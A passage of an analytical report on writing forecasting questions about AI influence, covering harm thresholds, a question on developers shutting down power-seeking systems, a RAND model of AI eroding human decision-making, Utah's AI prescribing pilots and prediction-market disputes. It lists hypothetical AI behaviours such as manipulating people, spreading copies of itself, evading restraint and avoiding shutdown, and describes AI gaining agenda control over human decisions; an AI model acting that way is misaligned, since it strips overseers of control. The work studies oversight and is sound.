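| Blocked votes | 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy's national election | Felony convictions disenfranchise about 2.5% of voting-age Americans |
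| Restricted travel | More than 3% of residents for three months | 81,000 people in the US were on the No Fly List in 2016 |
| Restricted internet access | More than 10% of the population for three months | None |
| Restricted housing or jobs | More than 5% of citizens for a year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

The British figure is close to the threshold for frozen assets, which is 1% of the population. The UK had about 67 million people in 2020, so 800,000 accounts would be about 1.2% of the population if each belonged to a different person. But many people and companies have several accounts, and a bank may freeze one for only a few days while it checks a payment. If one account in ten stayed frozen for a year, the share would be 0.12% at most. The one-year rule therefore probably keeps existing fraud controls from meeting this condition.

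Even that conclusion depends on what counts as AI and what counts as preventing access. The criteria don't define an AI system. A rule that holds every transfer above £10,000 is automated, but few people would call it AI. The criteria also leave unclear whether a bank's software "prevented" a customer from reaching the money if it flagged a suspicious transfer and an employee then ordered the freeze.

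The Chinese case falls far short of the other asset threshold, which is half a percent of GDP. For China in 2022, that was around $90 billion, about 18 times what the banks froze. The alleged cause was fraud by the banks' shareholders.

The voting threshold is harder to reach by accident, since it is about twice the share of Americans who can't vote because of a conviction. The most likely misleading Yes would come from a government passing a law to disqualify many voters and using AI to find them on the electoral roll. That would be a serious harm, but the legislators would have caused it rather than the AI.

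The travel threshold is easier to reach than the comparison with the No Fly List suggests, because the criteria also count the loss of a driving licence. The list covered about 0.025% of the US population, and the threshold of 3% is 120 times as much. But a transport authority could reach 3% of residents if its software automatically suspended licences over unpaid fines.

Internet access is the weakest part of the question. The criteria cover restrictions on "parts or functions of the internet" if those parts or functions are legal at the time. Suppose a country's mobile networks block adult sites by default and use machine learning to decide which sites to block. Those sites are legal, the filter runs all year, and it could easily affect more than a tenth of the population. Software that estimated users' ages and locked teenagers out of parts of a popular website might also count. On a literal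 reading, some country may have met this condition before the question opened, and the criteria have no start date to exclude that. State censorship, however, might not count if the government has made the blocked material illegal.

For housing and jobs, the answer depends on what "legally restricting" means. It could mean that the law itself excludes people, as it bars some sex offenders from living near schools, in which case 5% of citizens is a very high threshold. If it means only that the restriction is lawful, then software that landlords use to screen tenants, or employers use to screen applicants, might already restrict 5% of citizens in some country.

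The phrase "in a given country" makes all five thresholds easier to meet. In a country of 12,000 people, 1% of the population is 120, and a software fault at one bank could freeze that many accounts. McCaslin and colleagues avoided this problem in a question about robots doing physical work by counting only countries with at least 20 million people. CX30 should use the same minimum.

On average, the superforecasters gave CX30 a 16% chance of resolving Yes, and the experts gave it 37%. It is hard to know how much of either figure reflects fear of AI rather than the loose wording. A forecaster who noticed the problem with internet filters should give a high probability of Yes, but barely change their estimate of the danger if it resolved Yes.

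### The missing response

The expert's original idea also required that the lockout cause significant harm and that the response be insufficient, such as a "crappy workaround" or "security theater". The finished question omits both conditions. It uses thresholds for numbers and duration as a proxy for harm but doesn't assess whether the response was sufficient.

That omission could change what a Yes means. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, was surprised that experts thought a warning shot would make extinction so much more likely. A warning shot might suggest that AI is more dangerous than people had thought, but it could also push governments and companies to take the danger seriously, and Aldred was unsure which effect would be larger.

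The missing condition would have dealt with much of this objection. For anyone interested in influence, the response to a harm may matter more than the harm itself. Suppose a government's fraud software wrongly freezes the savings of 2% of the population. If a court orders the money released, parliament bans the software and the victims get compensation, people have shown that they can still overrule it. If the government apologises but keeps using the same software, that shows people can't overrule it. CX30 resolves Yes in both cases as long as the freeze lasts a year.

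An inadequate response is hard to define. CX50, the question about a million deaths, kept a version of the condition. A panel of experts has to judge whether the world's response within two years reduced the chance of a similar disaster over the following three years by less than 10%. Nobody can observe that reduction, so the panel would be making its own forecast. A better approach is to ask two questions, one on whether the event happens and one on whether something specific, such as a court suspending the system, follows within a year.

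### A developer shuts down its own system

ZA50 looks for a different warning. It resolves Yes if, by 2050, AI developers try to disable or destroy a system of their own that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it has displayed power-seeking behaviour. The developers may act by choice or because a regulator forces them to. Any one of these behaviours is enough, if the system does it autonomously:

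- acquiring a large amount of computing power
- opening or taking over a bank account or crypto wallet
- trying to manipulate people into acting on its behalf
- breaking into the controls of infrastructure or a factory
- acquiring, seizing or interfering with weapons
- spreading copies of itself, or evading its developers' or users' attempts to restrain it
- hacking

The superforecasters' rating of ZA50 depended less on a single opinion than their rating of CX30 did. When McCaslin and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, ZA50 ranked above the other long-range questions 87% of the time. The event in ZA50 is also closer to influence than most harms are, because an AI system that controls money, computing power or infrastructure has some power over the people who need them.

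The criteria require the shutdown to come "after" the behaviour, whereas the expert wrote about conflicts that "cause" a shutdown. Developers routinely retire old models. If a model tried to manipulate a tester in March and the company replaced it with a newer version in November, the question could resolve Yes even though the company would have retired it anyway. It is also unclear from the criteria whether behaviour in a test counts. Developers try to provoke hacking and deception in tests so that they can find them before release, and a model that breaks into a simulated bank harms nobody.

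The $5 million threshold excludes very little. The question includes an estimate that AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that played the board game Go, cost $35 million. The word "disable" is vague, since it could mean deleting a model, withdrawing it from sale, or ending one session in which an agent misbehaved.

ZA50 can also miss the behaviour it was written to catch, because it stays at No if the developer does nothing. The company might not notice the behaviour, might retrain the model and carry on, or might find the system too profitable to switch off. A company or government that depended heavily on an AI system would be especially reluctant to disable it, so the indicator could become less sensitive as AI influence grows. A developer also can't disable copies that other people have downloaded. The public may hear of a shutdown only if the developer discloses it.

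### How much one answer can settle

If harmful events are as informative as supporters of tracking them hope, they should help people who disagree about AI risk to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute tested something close to this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were experts concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

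They barely converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. The participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or by about 5%.

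This is partly because, as the Forecasting Research Institute points out, two sides would already disagree less if a single question could be expected to remove most of their disagreement. A question's score is also an average over both possible answers, and one answer may move people much further than the other. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and considers a question with a 20% chance of Yes. A Yes would more than triple the sceptic's estimate, to 3.37%, and a No would lower it to 0.41%, yet the question scores only 5–10% of the maximum.

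The collaboration gives the harm view some support. Theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics, who said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. Near-term economic effects explained little of the disagreement. But the METR question is about a test result, which could come well before any harm. The finding is also not independent of the conditional trees study, because the same eight superforecasters took part in both.

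A harmful event may not change a forecaster's estimate of the risk of extinction. The data that the institute published with the project, *adversarial-collab*, include a sceptic under the alias Eve, who considered a question about cyberattacks. For the answer to be yes, AI had to play a part in at least half of the ten most expensive attacks before 2030, and a security breach had to kill or injure at least 100 people. Eve gave this a 15% chance and put the risk of extinction at 3% whether or not it happened, so the question's value of information was zero for her. She could have thought such attacks were terrible but still seen them as ordinary crime with better tools.

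The two camps were furthest apart on a question about influence. Participants gave the year by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force determining the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. A sceptic who expects displacement that late could reasonably treat a Yes resolution of CX30 in 2029 as a banking scandal.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

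In 2026, forecasters thought a serious accident or attack involving AI was likely by 2050. In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened at all, it had a 50% chance of happening by 2035 and a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the medians puts the probability of such an event by 2035 at roughly 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters.

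The death threshold is much lower than the damage threshold. Even valuing each life at $10 million, 50 deaths come to $500 million, or 0.5% of the damage threshold. The question will probably resolve because of deaths, and one badly controlled train or power failure could cause that many.

Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure, and next most often from military systems. Most such harms would be weak evidence of AI influence. For example, a criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital gains power over the hospital, but the AI system doesn't. An error in a power grid's control software would be more informative if the operators had stopped checking its decisions, but a death count wouldn't show whether they had.

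A question that measures damage in dollars has to say whether lost wages count and whether to subtract any benefits. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Westerman and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds. One panellist complained that a $1 million threshold for harm was already meaningless, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. If AI put 200 graphic designers who earned $50,000 each out of work for a year, the loss would be $10 million, even if everyone else benefited. With two million such workers, it would be $100 billion. Questions that add up deaths over time need a similar rule. If driverless cars replaced human drivers and killed 100 people a year where humans had killed thousands, a simple count would record a harm even though fewer people died.

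A broader definition of harm makes questions even harder to resolve. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the 272 experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes under current trajectories. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms, so these estimates aren't directly comparable with the institute's survey, which sounds far less alarming. Intangible harm is closest to what people fear about AI influence, and it is about as hard to observe as influence itself.

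The institute's survey also included a question on when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and superforecaster gave even odds of this by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, but someone who wanted to know whether governments would intervene might well have counted it.

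Some harms are easier to write questions about because an organization already publishes regular figures on them. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The median expert on the institute's panel expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. For political harm, the survey used the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which classed two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that this number would reach four or more by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. Both measures are easy to look up, but neither shows whether AI was responsible. The cybercrime figure could rise because more victims report their losses, and a democracy could become authoritarian with AI playing very little part.

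## The case for measuring who makes decisions

Economic statistics and counts of harmful events both measure outcomes, which have many causes. Another approach is to examine how decisions are made. To find out whether software has gained influence over a benefits office, for example, an observer would ask who there can approve a claim, who can refuse one, and how often anybody disagrees with the software. The answers are more direct evidence of influence than revenue or deaths are. But few institutions keep such records, and fewer publish them.

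### Counting the groups that can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, gives this approach a mathematical form. The model is based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach collective decisions. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking which groups are decisive, how large the minimal coalitions are, and how many of their members are humans and how many are AI systems.

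In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions, one for each possible group of three. Groups of four or five can also settle a vote, but they contain at least one member they don't need. At first, all ten minimal coalitions are entirely human. If AI systems replace two of the members, one of the ten is still all human, six need two humans, and three need only one. The table shows what happens as AI systems take more of the seats.

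| AI members | Three humans | Two humans, one AI | One human, two AIs | Three AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The third replacement matters most, because from then on the AI systems can settle decisions without the humans, who can no longer settle any by themselves. Minimal coalitions have three members in every row, so tracking their size alone would show no change. Measures of their composition also change at different rates. The average number of humans in a minimal coalition falls by 0.6 with each replacement, while the number of these coalitions that are all human drops from ten to four with the first. Anyone writing a forecasting question about "human participation" in decisions would have to specify which number to use.

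Counting seats also assumes that members vote independently. If the two AI members were copies of one model and always voted the same way, they would win every vote unless all three humans opposed them. If each human voted by tossing a coin, the pair would win seven times out of eight. An observer would need the voting records to discover that the two always vote together.

### Three routes and an end state

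Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which AI reduces human agency. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power, as in the committee with two AI members. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people decide. If the committee instead drops two of its five members because software now does their share of the work, two people can settle a vote that used to need three, even though every coalition is still all human.

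The third route is agenda control, which is influence gained by choosing which options reach the people who decide. Suppose a committee of five humans has to pick a site for a clinic from twelve proposals, and software forwards the three it rates best. Four of the members would have preferred a site next to the railway station, but they never hear of it because the software dropped it. The committee chooses another site by three votes to two. It still has ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. On the committee with two AI members, the counts would still be one, six and three. The counts stay the same because they measure only who can choose among the options presented, and the software changed which options were presented.

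In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three routes and "practically invisible", because people don't know about the options they never saw. Albania's plan to have Diella oversee tender specifications may be an example.

Agenda control can be measured, though. The clinic committee could keep the full list of proposals and, for a random sample of decisions, have its members rank every proposal. If they often preferred one the software had dropped, the software would be changing outcomes. Human clerks draw up shortlists too, so the fair comparison is with how often members prefer a proposal that a clerk dropped. The test takes up some of the time the software was supposed to save, so a busy committee might never run it unless somebody insisted.

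The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Taken literally, this describes a human dictator, and also a committee that requires unanimity on everything, because only the full committee can then decide. To know how close an institution is to losing human control, forecasters therefore have to look at who is in the coalitions as well as how many are left.

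Boudreaux worries about the version where AI systems hold the power. He gives RAND three reasons people might not get it back: the AI systems would have to agree to return it, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. The loss of skills is the easiest of these to check in advance. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A hospital, for example, could switch off its scheduling software for a day and see whether the staff could cope.

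The model's main limitation for forecasting is that most decisions don't involve a vote. A caseworker who has to sign every benefit decision is a decisive coalition of one human, whether she studies each file or signs whatever the software recommends. The coalitions describe formal authority, so an observer also needs to know how people use it.

### Overrides, time and planted errors

Boudreaux suggests three trends to watch: how often humans override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI system has authority over. He puts more weight on the trends than on any single figure, because thousands of individually sensible decisions to delegate can together leave no human really deciding anything.

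Override rates look like the most useful of the three, but, as with purchases by AI agents, a low rate may mean either that the recommendations are good or that reviewers have stopped checking them. Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 recommendations a month, and their reviewers never reverse a correct one.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 25 | 100 |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 80% | 20% |
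| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Errors that get through | 5 | 80 |

Both offices have an override rate of 2%, but people in the first are supervising a fairly reliable system, while people in the second are approving almost everything, including four out of five mistakes. More data on overrides wouldn't distinguish the offices, because nobody knows in advance which recommendations are wrong.

Planted errors solve this problem. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, the LessWrong post that doubted figures on AI use, proposes testing human overseers with cases they ought to flag and counting how many they miss. If a tester slipped 50 faulty recommendations into each office's queue, the reviewers in Office A would catch about 40 and those in Office B about 10. The tester could then estimate the software's error rate by dividing Office B's 2% override rate by its 20% catch rate, which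 gives 10%. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. An obviously wrong recommendation, such as a pension for a six-year-old, would make the reviewers look better than they are. The tester also has to remove any planted error the reviewers miss before it affects somebody.

A commenter on the post adds that such tests focus on failures that somebody has already thought of and can easily stage. They also leave out an institution's incentives. Reviewers may spot an error and keep quiet because they fear liability, or report it and wait months for a correction. It would make sense to record both whether a reviewer noticed the problem and how long the correction took.

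Review time is easier to measure, since software can log when a case opens and when the reviewer approves it. It is most useful for identifying approvals that were too fast for the reviewer to have read the file, such as 20 pages approved in four seconds. A ten-minute gap is harder to interpret because the reviewer may have spent it doing something else.

### Utah hands over authority in stages

Utah is an unusually well-documented example. The state's AI office can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the field agrees. In October 2026, Utah allowed software from Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages.

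| Stage | Who has to agree before the patient gets a prescription | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1: first 100 patients | The software and two physicians | None described |
| 2: up to 500 patients | The software | A physician reviews every case, at least weekly |
| 3 | The software | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

In the RAND model's terms, and leaving aside the patient and the pharmacist, the minimal coalition for issuing a prescription shrinks from three members to one, the software, between the first and second stages. Between the second and third stages, the coalition doesn't change, but the share of routine prescriptions that a physician ever looks at falls from 100% to 10%. An observer would need to measure both the minimal coalition and the share of prescriptions physicians look at to detect both changes.

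According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription in these pilots goes out under the licence of a human physician, who is the prescriber of record. A researcher who counted names on prescriptions would wrongly conclude that physicians were still making all the decisions.

This is still a long way from the model's end state, in which one coalition decides everything. The software can choose only from a short list of treatments that humans approved in advance, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, and it must turn away or refer children, pregnant women and people with severe acne. Humans therefore have agenda control over the software. The state can also end the agreement at any time, and a severe adverse event would return the whole pilot to full human review.

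A forecaster could write a question about the move to the third stage, because it requires written approval from the state. Nolla says the first two stages will last at least four and eight weeks, so a pilot that began on October 5 could not reach the third before December 28, 2026. The forecaster would have to define the third stage, because accounts of it differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly review of a sample, while the company and the state's AI office both describe a monthly one. The best source is the signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which incorporates the company's safety protocol. The parties can change the contract if they all agree in writing, so the forecaster should also state whether later amendments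 count.

### What the first override figures show

Nolla's pilot is too new to have produced much data, but an earlier one has. Since January 2026, Doctronic's software has been recommending whether to renew prescriptions. In May, Utah published results from the first five months, when a physician still had to approve every renewal. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, before approving the other 9%.

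A second physician then reviewed the disagreements. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians thought the renewal was appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The override rate is therefore 9% if only the first physician's opinion counts and 3% if approval from either physician is enough. If the 31% of referrals that physicians considered overcautious also count as disagreements with the software, the rate is about 15% of all cases.

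The 97% figure deserves less weight than the 91%. The second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved renewals, they might have objected to some of them. Under a rule like Nolla's, which requires 95% agreement with physicians to move to the next stage, Doctronic would fail with the 91% figure and pass with the 97% figure.

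Physicians also disagree with one another. *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck that Utah's AI office presented to the medical licensing board, states that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. If two physicians who judge the same cases separately differ 9% of the time, a 9% override rate is no evidence against the software, and a 1% rate would suggest that the reviewers were deferring to it. An institution could check for deference without planting any errors by having some reviewers write down their own decision before they see the software's recommendation. Boudreaux similarly sets out his ideas in his own work before he asks a model anything, because he tends to accept whatever it gives him.

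None of this shows how carefully the physicians read the cases. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, although the state has begun an independent evaluation. Nolla's chief medical adviser is on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. These reviewers may well be conscientious, but their agreement with the software allows the company to reduce the reviewing, so an inattentive reviewer would speed up the handover. The state says outside auditors will examine decision logs and test the software's safeguards, and an outside team has already found potential weaknesses in how Doctronic's system handles users who try to trick it. Planted errors would test the physicians as well as the software, and would be most valuable in the first stage, before the agreement rate allows the company to move to the second.

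The scope of the software's authority is easier to follow, because Utah publishes the list of permitted drugs in each agreement. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a system after its adoption, with less scrutiny than the system first received. Doctronic hopes to add drugs to its initial list of 191. So far, though, the state has tightened some terms by removing two drugs and raising the requirement for reaching the second phase from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of medications.

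The pilot also caused a dispute over who should have approved it. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The department replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, and the pilot continued. The pilot had not needed the board's approval, so the decision to let software into the coalition fell to a smaller group of officials than the board wanted. The AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

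### Who would publish the data

The main objection to measuring decisions is that almost nobody else publishes figures like Utah's. A bank has no obvious reason to reveal how often its loan officers overrule its software, and may never have counted. A ministry might consider the same information confidential. Without a published source, a question about override rates can't be resolved, however well "override" is defined.

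Governments could require audits, but auditing an AI developer would not be enough, because the reviewers who matter work for the developer's customers. Boudreaux says he and Moon are developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. Their report also recommends minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields such as military applications and critical infrastructure, and suggests that the US standards agency NIST could treat the composition of coalitions as one measure of AI risk.

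Utah shows that the reply is realistic, at least on a small scale. State law requires the AI office to audit companies while their agreements are in force. The companies running these treatment pilots must report monthly on safety and quarterly on how often physicians agree with the software, how often it refers cases to them, and what users complain about. But Utah could demand this because the companies wanted an exemption from its rules. A supermarket chain that lets software choose its suppliers needs no exemption, so a legislature would have to pass a law to get the same information, probably against the companies' wishes.

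Mandatory reporting would also give institutions a reason to manipulate the figures. If a regulator treated a low override rate as a sign of inattention, a manager could tell staff to reverse a few harmless recommendations every week. A test with planted errors is harder to game if outsiders choose the errors and reviewers don't know when to expect them. It would also give forecasters the share of planted errors that human reviewers catch, a number that can fall as well as rise. No such data series exists yet, which is the strongest argument for continuing to use economic statistics for now.

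## Disputed resolutions on forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Most questions about AI influence will have to rely on sources less clear-cut than official statistics, such as ministers' statements or news reports, and people who read the same rules may disagree about the answer. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out according to the answer to a question, have a large record of such disagreements. That record suggests that clearer wording would prevent some disputes, but would help much less when people agree on what the rules mean and disagree about what happened.

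### How Metaculus and Polymarket settle questions

Metaculus leaves both resolution and annulment to its own administrators. Polymarket, a leading prediction market, hands contested questions to outsiders. Its international platform, which has most of its trading, uses a system called UMA, in which the judges are people who hold a cryptocurrency of the same name. Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, an investigation for Barron's, and Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, describe the process:

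1. Someone proposes an answer and puts up money as a bond.
2. Other people have a set period in which to challenge the answer. If nobody does, it becomes final.
3. A first challenge resets the question, and someone proposes an answer again.
4. A second challenge sends the question to a vote. Voting lasts 48 to 96 hours, and each token carries one vote.
5. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens to the winning side.

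Voters' choices stay hidden until voting ends, according to DL News, but voters can announce them in the online chat where they debate. In October 2026, *Whether Is Not When* still described Polymarket as settling disputes by token vote.

The penalty in the last step falls on voters in the minority, whether or not they are right. It should encourage honesty, since a voter who expects everyone else to choose the true answer will choose it too. But on an ambiguous question, a voter makes money by guessing what the other voters will say.

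The rules can also change while a question is open. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, studied 185,550 Polymarket questions and found 1,549 clarifications by their creators. In 83% of the cases with exact dates, the clarification came after the question entered the system but before anyone proposed an answer. A forecast might therefore be scored under rules written after it was made.

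Polymarket's rival Kalshi judges its own markets.

### How often people challenge an answer

Polymarket told Barron's that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a UMA vote over the previous 12 months. Other counts are higher, partly because they include markets that had one challenge but never reached a vote.

| What counts as a dispute | Share | Out of | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A UMA vote | 0.21% | All Polymarket markets | 12 months to May 2026 | Polymarket, quoted by Devor |
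| At least one challenge | 0.31% (1,634) | 529,408 markets with a dispute record | January 2023 to May 2026 | Mahrous |
| At least one challenge | 0.40% (558) | 140,582 markets | Up to October 2025 | Wen and colleagues |

The middle figure comes from *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026), which covers almost every market that Polymarket resolved in those years.

In the Wall Street Journal investigation *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, Osipovich and Kessler (2026) reported more than 1,150 disputes in 2026 by mid-May, already more than in all of 2025. But Polymarket had also grown greatly. Roughly 597,000 of the resolved markets in Mahrous' data opened in the first five months of 2026, so 1,150 disputes would be about 0.2% of them, close to the company's figure.

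These low rates are not very reassuring for anyone writing questions about AI influence. The 0.31% of markets with a dispute accounted for 8.6% of the money traded, because people argue more about big markets. Dispute rates also vary by subject. Mahrous found disputes in 0.07% of markets on the number of games in a tennis set, but in 1.00% of markets on what Trump and other political or media figures would mention. The rate was 0.15% when a sports official supplied the answer and 1.64% when the answer depended on whether a public figure or news outlet used a particular word. A question on whether a minister will credit an AI system with a decision is much more like the markets about Trump than those about tennis.

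### Judges with money on the answer

*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the answer. The newsletter Briefs puts the number of such disputes at more than 300.

Devor found a much higher share, 72%, in a random sample of 50 markets that went to a vote over a four-month period. In 36 of them, voters had bets on the outcome, and those voters always voted the way they had bet. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so chance alone can't explain the gap between Barron's figure and the Journal's. The two investigations may have counted different kinds of disputes or linked voters to trading accounts differently.

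Voting the way one bet doesn't prove dishonesty, because somebody who sincerely thinks the answer is No will bet and vote that way. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the votes in question had not changed the outcome. Polymarket's defence is that voters lose tokens if they vote for the wrong answer, but that penalty won't deter a voter who stands to win $100,000 on a bet and lose $1,000 worth of tokens. A few people could also form a majority, since the ten largest wallets hold more than half of the voting power in most disputes.

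One prominent voter, known as Scout, admitted to the Journal that he regularly judged markets he had bet on, and argued that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". The people who follow an obscure question closely do often have money on it, but a platform could pay someone to follow the question just as closely and forbid them to bet.

### What clearer wording achieves

Mahrous provides the best evidence on whether the wording of a market's rules affects disputes. The study compared each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. The odds of a dispute were 23% higher for each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules. In a separate comparison, the odds of a dispute were about five times as high for markets with no identifiable source as for markets settled by an automatic data feed.

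Markets with a clause for awkward cases, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute, probably because writers add these clauses when they expect trouble. Among markets with such clauses, those that covered more of the awkward cases had fewer disputes, so the higher odds are not a reason to leave the clauses out.

These results are all correlations, and a complicated subject could lead to both difficult rules and disputes. They still support the usual advice to write simply and name a source.

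Wen and colleagues are more sceptical that wording causes disputes. They gave language models the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones and asked which would be disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes come mainly from outside events, such as conflicting reports or late confirmation. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because bad wording could cause disputes even if these models were poor at spotting it. Mahrous' statistical model, which also used each market's topic and type of source, did better. Given one disputed market and one undisputed market, it ranked the disputed one as riskier 78% of the time.

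Disputes are so rare that individual ones are hard to predict. If a platform reviewed the 5% of its new markets that seemed most likely to be disputed, it would catch only 27% of future disputes, and about 98% of the markets it reviewed would never have been disputed.

### Whether Zelenskyy wore a suit

In 2025, Polymarket asked whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit between May 22 and June 30. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he wore no tie.

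The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the answer proposed on July 1 was Yes, but after nine days and several challenges, the final answer was No. UMA voters had already decided in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit. Trading totaled $242 million, more than half of it in the last six days, when people were mostly betting on how UMA voters would decide rather than on what Zelenskyy wore. The losing side accused large token holders of manipulating the vote. Lambur denied this, and The Defiant found no proof of it.

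A definition would have prevented most of this dispute. If the rules had required a jacket and trousers of the same fabric and stated whether he needed a tie, a photograph would have settled the question. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people wouldn't think of it as one. A technical definition could therefore have produced a false positive, but traders would have known about that possibility before they bet.

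Words like "autonomous", "advise" and "decide" are at least as hard to define as "suit", and the draft question about Diella used the even vaguer "have a say". Defining them is worthwhile, but may only shift the argument to another point. In a case described by the law firm Steptoe, traders bet about $57 million on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl. She appeared briefly during the halftime show, dancing and mouthing lyrics without a microphone.

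Kalshi had anticipated this problem, and its rules excluded dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument. But Kalshi considered it unclear whether she had sung, so it stopped trading and paid out at the last market price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Polymarket resolved its market as Yes. Anyone comparing forecasts between the two platforms would have found different outcomes for the same performance.

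In June 2026, a Polymarket contract on peace between the United States and Iran was disputed over the word "permanent". Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports that the two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the contract required a permanent end to hostilities. The dispute was much larger than the one over a bitcoin sale by the company Strategy, which The Defiant valued at $85 million. Nobody can observe on the day of signing whether an agreement will be permanent, so a better rule would refer to something in its text, such as the absence of an expiry date. A question about whether a ministry has permanently handed a decision to an AI system would need a similar rule.

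### A restriction that didn't count

Precise rules can also exclude the event that people care about. In June 2026, the US directive on two Anthropic models came too late to count for the Forecasting Research Institute's question about governments restricting an AI system's initial release.

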